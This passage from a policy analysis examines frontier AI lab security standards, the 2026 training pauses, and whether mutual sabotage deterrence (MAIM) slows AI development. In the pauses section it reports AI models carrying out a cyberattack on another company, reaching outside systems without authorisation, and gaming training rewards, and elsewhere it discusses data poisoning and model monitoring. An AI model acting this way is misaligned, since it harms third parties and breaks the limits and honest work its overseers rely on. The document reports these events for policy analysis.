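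Such a limit would make it much harder to train one model across several sites, because the sites have to exchange very large updates. The SL5 draft would make laboratories carry any larger transfer on encrypted disks. It suggests sites might exchange updates this way once a day, but calls the idea speculative and says training across sites may be infeasible. New training data would also have to wait in a separate area while automated checks and human reviewers look for poisoned text. Thiergart and colleagues admit that current checks would miss text poisoned by a sophisticated attacker.

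Staff vetting makes it harder for a foreign service to plant or recruit an insider. The draft sorts employees into five tiers, and for the top two it includes interviews with candidates and their references. Thiergart said in her talk that American security clearances take too long for AI companies, which also employ many foreign specialists they couldn't replace. A laboratory with a slow vetting process could therefore lose some of its best researchers as well as time.

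She also warned that the strict separation of information common in secret government programmes would have "prohibitive productivity costs". This is a particular problem for protecting research methods. A laboratory can lock up model weights while most of its staff carry on as before, but protecting an idea often means keeping it from colleagues who could have built on it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways to steal research methods and propose a separate set of five security levels for them.

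Verified hardware protects against tampered parts and intruders who control the server around an AI chip. The SL5 draft calls for chips that decrypt data only inside the processor and can block access by the rest of the machine. It finds that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the server's main processor for some of this protection, and says chipmakers need years to develop such features. Inspections also take time, and delaying every chip delivery by a month would put the laboratory a month behind.

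Protected sites have guards, controlled entrances and shielding that stops eavesdroppers from picking up the equipment's signals. This protection burdens both construction and staff. Thiergart doubts that leading engineers would agree to move to a data centre in the desert. Under the draft, they could work from remote offices over encrypted links, but those offices would have to meet the same standard as the data centre.

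### Copies, spares and recovery

Measures against theft can make it harder to recover from destruction. Backups protect against a fire or a bomb, but every extra copy of the weights is another one to steal. RAND warns that a thief can still succeed if a less secure copy exists anywhere. At SL5, RAND also rules out any alternative way to recover lost encryption keys, so losing the keys would be as bad as losing the weights. Engineers could not connect outside devices to the isolated network even to fix a critical fault, which might prolong an outage.

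A laboratory could keep a few encrypted copies of its checkpoints at equally well-protected sites. It would have more places to guard, but it would not have to repeat months of training after a fire. Checkpoints also help laboratories recover from problems other than sabotage. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on its Claude Mythos Preview model after the model began to find ways to earn rewards without doing its tasks, then resumed from an earlier checkpoint. A laboratory that caught sabotage early would make the same repair.

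Dispersing chips among several sites limits the loss from one attack, and Yandex benefited from having somewhere to move its supercomputers. A laboratory that held back 5 percent of its compute for emergencies while its total grew 2.2-fold a year would run about three weeks behind where it could have been. It could avoid most of this delay by using the spare chips to serve customers until it needed them. WilmerHale recommends keeping critical spare parts and checking whether backup sites share a substation, supplier or water source, because the failure of a shared source could stop them all. It also advises operators to test whether a site can run without help from its suppliers.

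### The pauses of 2026

In July, models that OpenAI was testing planned and carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI didn't find out until a week later, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for release. This form of training rewards a model for completing tasks.

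The second trigger was Astra's hacking ability. On 7 August OpenAI said it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level in its internal safety policy. At that level, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused all internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. A significant number of these tasks were still on hold on 18 August.

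| Company | Work that stopped | Duration | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for release | Two weeks | The attack on Hugging Face by its own models |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | More than two weeks, until 28 August | The attack and the growing abilities of its models |
| OpenAI | Astra work that fell short of the new requirements | From 7 August; much of it for at least 11 days | Astra's hacking ability |
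| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | A month at most, until 1 October | A research model that got limited internet access in September |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments | Several weeks; some remained paused on 31 August | Unauthorised access to outside systems by Claude models |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the date for the largest run and reports that some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September. A spokesperson told Forlini that the pause and the extra safety work had delayed Astra's release by "a certain number of weeks".

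Anthropic paused its training environments (the simulated tasks in which a model practises) after reporting three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company wanted time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen the barriers around its tests. Most of the training had resumed by the end of August.

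None of these pauses was a response to foreign sabotage, but an earlier Anthropic effort had more to do with outside attackers. In April the company decided that Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and put security ahead of other work, including research where necessary. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers temporarily left model training to help. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their normal work.

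OpenAI wrote that the new requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it did not say how much later any future model would arrive. A two-week pause in one kind of training probably delays later models by less than two weeks, since other work continues. The main evidence for these delays comes from the companies themselves, and both companies had an interest in showing that they took the incidents seriously.

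The new monitoring may delay OpenAI more in the long run. The company estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the monitored models use when they run. If those models took up a quarter of OpenAI's compute (an assumed share), monitoring would use 5 percent of the total. That would put OpenAI about three weeks behind, the same delay as holding back 5 percent for emergencies.

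### Where and how to build data centres

Laboratories can avoid some of this disruption by planning for security before they build. IAPS argues that this is simpler and cheaper than changing a finished data centre, and that some features are impossible to add later. After consulting 21 specialists, it made four recommendations to Western governments:

- develop a security standard for AI data centres in phases, starting with today's best practice and working up to defences against states;
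- pay for research into neglected problems, such as attackers who work out secrets from a chip's power use or electromagnetic signals;
- set up a system in which companies and governments share information about attacks and near misses;
- find out which important components come from China and move their production to more trusted places.

IAPS's summary does not put a price on any of these. The last could easily delay construction if buyers had to wait for new factories. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, proposes a much more ambitious plan in which the government would build full-scale SL5 data centres, at a cost of very roughly tens of billions of dollars. Small prototypes would come first and would run finished models rather than train new ones.

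Brookings considers which work should be done in which country. A foreign government may be able to demand data under its own laws, and could use its control over a large site as leverage in a dispute. Reinforced buildings, underground halls, drone jamming and air defences could protect a site in a dangerous region, but Brookings, which gives no figures, calls them costly and doubts that they would reliably stop repeated swarms of cheap drones.

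Keeping everything at home could also cause delays. Permits and grid connections can take years in parts of the United States, while some foreign governments offer quick access to power. If turning down foreign sites left American laboratories with 10 percent less compute than planned, they would be about seven weeks behind at recent growth rates. Brookings' approach would shorten this delay, because American companies could serve customers from abroad and keep their most sensitive research at home.

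### Whether strict security costs more than theft

Critics of strict security worry that it would give away the lead it is supposed to protect. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind the best American ones. It quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, who said that with a lead this small "every month counts". The Indian Express reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks the companies have already chosen to put speed ahead of keeping out even hostile states.

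A month of security work would reduce a lead of six and a half months to five and a half, while a theft of the newest weights would eliminate the lead until the leader built a better model. If that month of work prevented even one such theft, it would probably be worthwhile.

A permanent slowdown is harder to justify. If security slowed the leader's research by 10 percent and the follower kept its pace, the leader would lose 1.2 months of its lead each year, and the lead would be gone in about five and a half years. With a 30 percent slowdown, it would be gone in less than two. A follower that learns from the leader's models would slow down too, so the lead would last longer, but the world frontier would advance more slowly.

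The pauses of 2026 suggest that better isolation and tighter access delay work by weeks rather than years. They don't show how much delay SL5 would cause, because no laboratory has tried it. The case for protecting weights is therefore much stronger than the case for strictly separating researchers from one another, which could cause the permanent slowdown that critics fear. This judgement would change if a rival could steal every new model and method, because the leader would then have no lead for a slowdown to reduce.

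A laboratory that adopts strict security alone would also fall behind American competitors that spend less on it, according to IFP. A foreign intelligence service could steal from one of those competitors instead, so the country might gain little. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) adds that each extra layer of defence costs a company more while much of the benefit goes to society. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) conclude that Washington should treat the laboratories' security as a national responsibility. Common rules would remove much of the disadvantage among American companies, but Chinese laboratories would not have to follow them.

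IFP and the SL5 Task Force both want to prepare the strictest measures now and let laboratories decide later whether to use them. This would avoid most of the burden on research in the meantime, but laboratories might switch the measures on too late. The SL5 draft is mainly for a laboratory close to automating AI research, and it notes that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. SL5 might not be available until 2029, and activating it would take six months, which is about as long as the whole American lead.

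## Whether the threat of sabotage slows development

Hendrycks and colleagues think the world would be safer if AI laboratories remained vulnerable to attack, although most governments would like theirs not to be. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the United States and China would each stay able to sabotage the other's most dangerous AI projects, and the fear of attack would discourage both from racing. If that works, the threat of sabotage alone could slow AI development.

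### The argument for MAIM

The argument has four steps:

1. A rival's superintelligence threatens a state's survival. A rival that controlled it might find the submarines and mobile launchers that a nuclear power needs in order to strike back. A rival that lost control of it would endanger everyone.
2. AI projects are easier to damage than to defend.
3. States will therefore threaten to sabotage a rival that tries to dominate through AI, and will do so if the threat fails.
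4. A government that expects rivals to wreck its project before it is finished will hold back.

The first step depends on one country being able to get far ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, think this would most plausibly happen through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers. The first country to manage this could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one, because its research would speed up before anyone else's did.

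Hendrycks and colleagues argue that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long as building a normal one and would raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Epoch AI considers one to two years typical for an ordinary site, so an underground one might take three to ten years. The owner would struggle to add chips later, and hackers or insiders could still attack it.

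A state could take the third step without starting with missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalation ladder that attackers would climb only as far as they had to.

| Rung | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading a developer's messages; spying on its staff's devices and its buildings |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing weights; degrading training runs; making chips fail more often |
| Open cyberattack | Disrupting data centres or power plants; deleting code |
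| Kinetic attack | Physically attacking data centres or power plants |
| Broader hostilities | Attacking many data centres at once; threatening targets unrelated to AI |

Some analysts think kinetic attacks are probably unnecessary because cyberattacks would be enough. There is little public evidence for this, since no cyberattack is known to have delayed a frontier model by months.

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side can destroy the other even after being hit first. Nuclear powers threaten to retaliate after an attack, but a state practising MAIM would strike before its rival finished building an AI system. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

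Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to maintain the stand-off deliberately. They recommend agreeing on the steps of escalation, building data centres far from cities and letting rivals inspect them. They also want formal understandings against fortifying large data centres, modelled on the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences. Leaving data centres vulnerable to sabotage is hard to reconcile with the strictest security levels for laboratories. Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep weights away from terrorists, but defences that could stop the best state hackers from stealing weights would also make it harder for those hackers to sabotage a training run.

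### Seeing the danger in time

A state can't time its threats well if it doesn't know how far its rival has progressed. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that chips, computing power and data centres, which spies can count most easily, are unreliable signs of progress. New algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from less data may matter as much. In January 2025 DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations, although American intelligence had followed Chinese AI for years.

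Arnold worries that the United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, or might miss a new model design and do nothing until it is too late.

False alarms could be common even if the intelligence were good. Suppose that one large AI project in 50 is dangerous, and that an intelligence service correctly flags 90 percent of the dangerous projects and wrongly flags 5 percent of the harmless ones (all invented figures). Of 1,000 projects, it would flag 18 dangerous ones and 49 harmless ones, so nearly three-quarters of its alarms would be false. A government would need much better evidence before bombing a project.

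Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They think MAIM reduces these risks by giving rivals a reason to accept inspections. They also think intelligence services are already watching, since spying on a rival's technology is their job.

This is a fair answer to the charge that MAIM causes the danger. It is weaker on whether the threat slows anyone down, because a laboratory that thinks its rivals can't see its work has less reason to stop. American laboratories may feel more watched than Chinese ones. American chief executives publicly discuss using AI to automate research, and Arnold thinks China can spy more easily because American companies have weak security and China tightly controls its own society.

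### Drawing the line early enough

*Refining MAIM* (2025) tests the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, and Hendrycks and Khoja attribute it to David Abecassis. Three of the conditions concern the red line, the act that would trigger sabotage. The rival must be unable to reach the forbidden goal without crossing the line, and the state making the threat must be able to monitor the line and explain clearly where it is.

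Hendrycks has proposed drawing the line at thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. Abecassis thinks this is about as late as a state could react. A laboratory moves towards automation gradually, so there may be no clear moment when it crosses the line. Its developers can improve a finished model further with extra training and software. They can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and a foreign government would know less than they do.

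He also finds the proposal circular. A state is supposed to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage, but without inspections it can't tell when to carry out the threat. It could threaten unrelated targets to force its rival to allow inspections, which would be closer to blackmail.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to disrupt it. If that proved too late, states could use inspections to enforce earlier limits. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need an exact line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. But they accept that a threshold as vague as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence,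 usually meaning AI that matches people at a wide range of tasks) would be useless.

The power grid is a weak example, because rivals may have had no reason to attack it in peacetime. A vague red line may still deter a cautious government, but it is less likely to deter a company that believes its competitors will get as close to the line as they can.

Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the gathering of large amounts of computing power in data centres. Inspectors could count these far more easily than they could judge a model's abilities. In modelling, attacks on chip factories also have the most effect years before the milestone they are meant to postpone. But a line that early would stop a lot of harmless AI, as Abecassis acknowledges, and governments would have to accept that before there was much proof of danger.

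### Whether the threat is believable

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that a state could rely on sabotage or would dare to try it. A nuclear missile almost certainly destroys its target, but a victim of AI sabotage can rebuild a data centre or move its training to another. A saboteur also has to fear retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney cite the same American position on cyberattacks as Hendrycks and Khoja but draw the opposite conclusion. If Washington might answer a serious cyberattack with nuclear weapons, China's leaders may prefer the risk of American superintelligence to the risk of nuclear war.

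The main reply is that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation or on knowing who carried out an attack, because repeated failures hold a project back whoever causes them. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to begin low on the escalation ladder, where an attack is less likely to start a war, and to show their resolve gradually. This reply is plausible for covert sabotage but doesn't help much with missile strikes, because the attacker would be obvious.

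Wildeford and Delaney also argue that countries regard training an AI model as normal and firing missiles at a data centre as unthinkable. The strikes of 2026 have made such attacks less unthinkable, but Iran, Russia and Ukraine were already at war, so their strikes are poor evidence that China or the United States would start a war over a training run.

#### What a threat has to cost

Even a believable threat of sabotage may not deter a state from racing. Iskander Rehman and two colleagues at RAND argued, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that a state loses its AI programme whether it gives in or races and is sabotaged, so it might as well race and hope to avoid sabotage.

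A simple calculation shows when this is right. Let V be what a government thinks superintelligence is worth to it, B the cost of the project, p the chance that sabotage stops it, and X any further harm the attacker would do if the sabotage succeeded. Racing then looks worthwhile if

(1 − p) × V > B + p × X

Suppose the prize, V, is worth 100 and the project's cost, B, is 5. If sabotage works half the time, the punishment, X, has to be at least 90 to make racing unattractive, which is nearly as large as the prize. If sabotage works 90 percent of the time, a punishment of about 6 is enough. At 95 percent, the project isn't worth starting even without punishment.

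Specialists call the first kind of threat deterrence by punishment and the last deterrence by denial. Abecassis thinks states will be unable to threaten denial convincingly, because a developer can go back to an earlier checkpoint and a missile campaign is unlikely to reach every site. In tabletop exercises he took part in, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects. This slowed both sides, but he had not yet seen it stop either. Without a convincing threat of denial, a state that wanted to stop its rival would have to threaten things other than AI, which makes war more likely.

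He admits that those exercises are a small, informal sample. He may also underestimate how much a delay matters. If the leader is only seven months ahead, a one-year delay puts its rival ahead, even though the leader's project survives. This argument fails if both sides sabotage each other equally, as they did in his exercises.

Hendrycks and Khoja also say the threat is useful even if the rival races anyway. The rival would have to spend money and effort on protection, which leaves less for research and raises B in the formula. The effect would be small if the government valued superintelligence as highly as the theory assumes, but fortifying a site could still delay a project by years.

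### If AI no longer needs large sites

MAIM depends on AI projects being large and easy to find. If better algorithms made it possible to build the same model with fewer chips, the developer could train it in an ordinary data centre or spread the work over many. Wildeford and Delaney expect this to make targeted attacks harder, and Arnold expects it to make monitoring harder.

Suppose a training run needs a one-gigawatt site today, and the computing power needed to train a model of the same quality halves every year. After three years the run would need 125 megawatts, and after five about 31, which many existing data centres could supply. After ten years it would need about one megawatt, and a rival looking for the project would have thousands of buildings to check.

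Hendrycks and Khoja answer that frontier development currently needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too big and hot to hide easily underground. A commenter who defended the paper under Wildeford and Delaney's article suggested that states might agree to keep their computing power concentrated so that it stayed vulnerable. Such an agreement would require a good deal of trust between governments.

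The objection applies less to the first superintelligence than to later copies. Better algorithms also make a large site more productive, so a country trying to build the first one has a strong reason to use the biggest site it can. MAIM might therefore restrain the leaders for a few years, then stop working as the same abilities became cheaper to develop. Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the stand-off to last for decades, but it would have to last long enough for states to agree on something better.

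### The CNAS report and the Chinese response

In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI* by Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration. The study examines how AGI might affect competition between the United States and China. It assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, without judging whether it will arrive, and considers what each government would do.

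Stokes disagrees with MAIM's first premise. He argues that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth and military strength at a reasonable cost, and might sometimes fail. He also thinks AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the central goal it is in Silicon Valley. If he is right, both governments have less reason to risk a war over AGI.

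He nevertheless considers what the United States could do if China were about to reach AGI first. It could damage the Chinese system through physical infiltration or a cyberattack, which he thinks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", or destroy data centres with missiles and bombs, which he calls the most dangerous option and the most likely to escalate. His recommendations include running an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene, preparing to steal or reverse engineer Chinese AGI, and opening diplomatic channels with China.

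Press coverage focused on bombing. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* reported that Stokes thought the United States "should" try to sabotage China's systems. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, introduced the same quotation with "could", which fits the report's list of options better. Both articles also claimed that Stokes treats AGI as inevitable, when he only assumes it for the sake of the analysis. The headlines had some basis, though. Stokes's report discusses preventive strikes before China has AGI, and he said at an online event in September that American agencies should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, called striking data centres over how China might use them in the future "the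 height of recklessness".

Chinese media reacted angrily. Global Times, a state newspaper, called talk of using force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". It noted that one of the think tank's founders, Kurt Campbell, later coordinated Asia policy at the White House, and warned that such ideas could become official policy. It also argued that no country's computers or chip plants would be safe once a rival could label them a strategic threat, and called for more international cooperation on AI. Guancha, a nationalist news site, wrote that the report justified attacking China's civilian infrastructure by citing a technology that doesn't yet exist.

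For MAIM to work as intended, China would have to regard such threats as a reason to slow down. The Global Times editorial instead presented them as American aggression that China would not allow to succeed. The editorial was written for the public, so it doesn't show what Chinese planners think, and it was responding to a report rather than an official American threat. Still, it suggests that Beijing might find it easier to condemn a real threat than to comply with it, at least in public.

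### RAND's alternative

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes a different way to prevent a disaster. In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means surviving it and still being able to respond. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. An enemy would then gain less by attacking, and the United States could get through a period in which a rival was ahead. Karl Mueller was also one of Rehman's co-authors on RAND's critique of MAIM.

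They write that the strategy is meant neither to win the race nor to limit its pace. It differs from MAIM most clearly on protection:

| | MAIM | AGI Rideout |
|---|---|---|
| If a rival gets AGI first | The danger may be too great to accept | The country prepares to withstand it |
| Protecting AI infrastructure | Heavy fortification looks like a bid for dominance | Resilience makes conflict less likely |
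| Intended effect on the pace of AI | Postpones superintelligence | None |

Both strategies draw on the Cold War. Hendrycks and colleagues treat a fortified data centre like a missile defence system, which could encourage its owner to take risks. Under Rideout, it is more like a hardened missile silo, which makes a surprise attack pointless. The silo comparison fits better if the owner mainly wants to keep existing systems running, and the missile defence comparison fits better if it is building something its rivals fear, but the two cases might look the same from outside.

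Rideout could still slow AI a little, because companies would spend money on spare sites and stronger defences that they could have spent on chips. It would also remove much of the pressure that MAIM relies on. If neither side could do the other lasting harm, each could race with less fear of sabotage, but a side that believed it could survive coming second would also have less reason to hurry.

### How the threat could speed AI up

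A laboratory that expects sabotage may try to finish before it happens. Suppose that once its project becomes alarming, there is a 5 percent chance each month that a rival disables it. If the project needs another 12 months, the chance of sabotage is about 46 percent. If the laboratory can finish in six, the chance falls to about 26 percent. It could save those months by renting more chips or cutting safety tests. It would gain less if its haste alarmed the rival and raised the monthly risk.

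Fear of sabotage also encourages secrecy. Arnold expects both countries to hide their progress and perhaps to spread false information that understates it. Each would then have to guess what the other was doing, and a nervous government might assume the worst and spend more on its own programme. The spying that MAIM needs could also speed up the country that is behind, because an agent who can report on a laboratory's progress can probably copy some of its methods.

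A government that feared an attack might take control of its best laboratory. It could move the laboratory to protected sites and give it chips that other companies were using. In Choussat's model, some attacks on the chip supply speed up the leading laboratory because the government responds in this way. A serious threat might have the same effect before any attack, and the laboratory would then gain other companies' chips without the country losing any.

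A RAND scenario exercise described in *Infinite Potential* gives some evidence of how officials and experts think under this kind of pressure. Participants considered what would happen if China reached AGI before an American company. They often favoured more investment, looser energy rules and giving laboratories access to sensitive or classified data. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would have a lasting advantage took more seriously the options that might help American AI but make a crisis less stable. The exercise was about losing the race, not sabotage, but a government that feared both would probably be tempted by the same options.

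In the worst case, each side attacks because it expects the other to. Arnold describes a spiral in which a government expects its rival to strike as soon as the government looks close to superintelligence, and so decides to strike first. The resulting war would probably slow AI in both countries, but MAIM is supposed to prevent such a war.

The threat of sabotage is more likely to slow a government's AI development if slowing down reliably ends the threat. If the rival can't verify the slowdown, or might attack anyway, the government has more reason to speed up and hide its work. MAIM is therefore more likely to slow AI if there are working inspections, but no inspection system for frontier AI exists between the United States and China.

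### Whether anyone has slowed down

Neither MAIM's defenders nor the critics discussed here name a government or laboratory that has slowed its AI work for fear of sabotage. In April 2025 Abecassis asked why there were no visible threats or acts of sabotage against AI progress, apart from export controls. There may still be unknown cases, since a government that backed down would have good reason to keep quiet about it.

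The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 are not evidence that the threat of sabotage slows development, because neither company stopped for fear of a foreign attack. Anthropic's earlier decision to move staff to security is a closer example, but the company was trying to protect its work and did not promise a rival that it would go slower.

Fear of attack may lead companies to spread out their data centres. After Iran's strikes in the Gulf, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger, a professor at Oxford, said firms might move from very large data centres to many small ones, according to Scroll.in. He expected the small ones to be safer but more expensive to run and less effective. His prediction was about data centres in general, but if AI companies did this with their training clusters, fear of sabotage would slow them in a way outsiders could measure.

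American companies have kept building enormous data centers above ground, which suggests that they don't yet take the threat of a strike on American soil very seriously. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) already described the position of the AI superpowers. They may be right that each side can damage the other's projects, but there is little sign that the threat has changed anyone's plans.

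Defenders of deterrence can answer that nobody has crossed the line yet. The threat is meant to deter projects close to a recursion, so ordinary growth in AI before then doesn't refute it. A better test would come if a government publicly tied the threat of sabotage to automated AI research when a rival's laboratory was about to begin it. OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. If Beijing made such a threat, OpenAI's decision to keep or change that date would be the first direct evidence of whether deterrence slows AI development.
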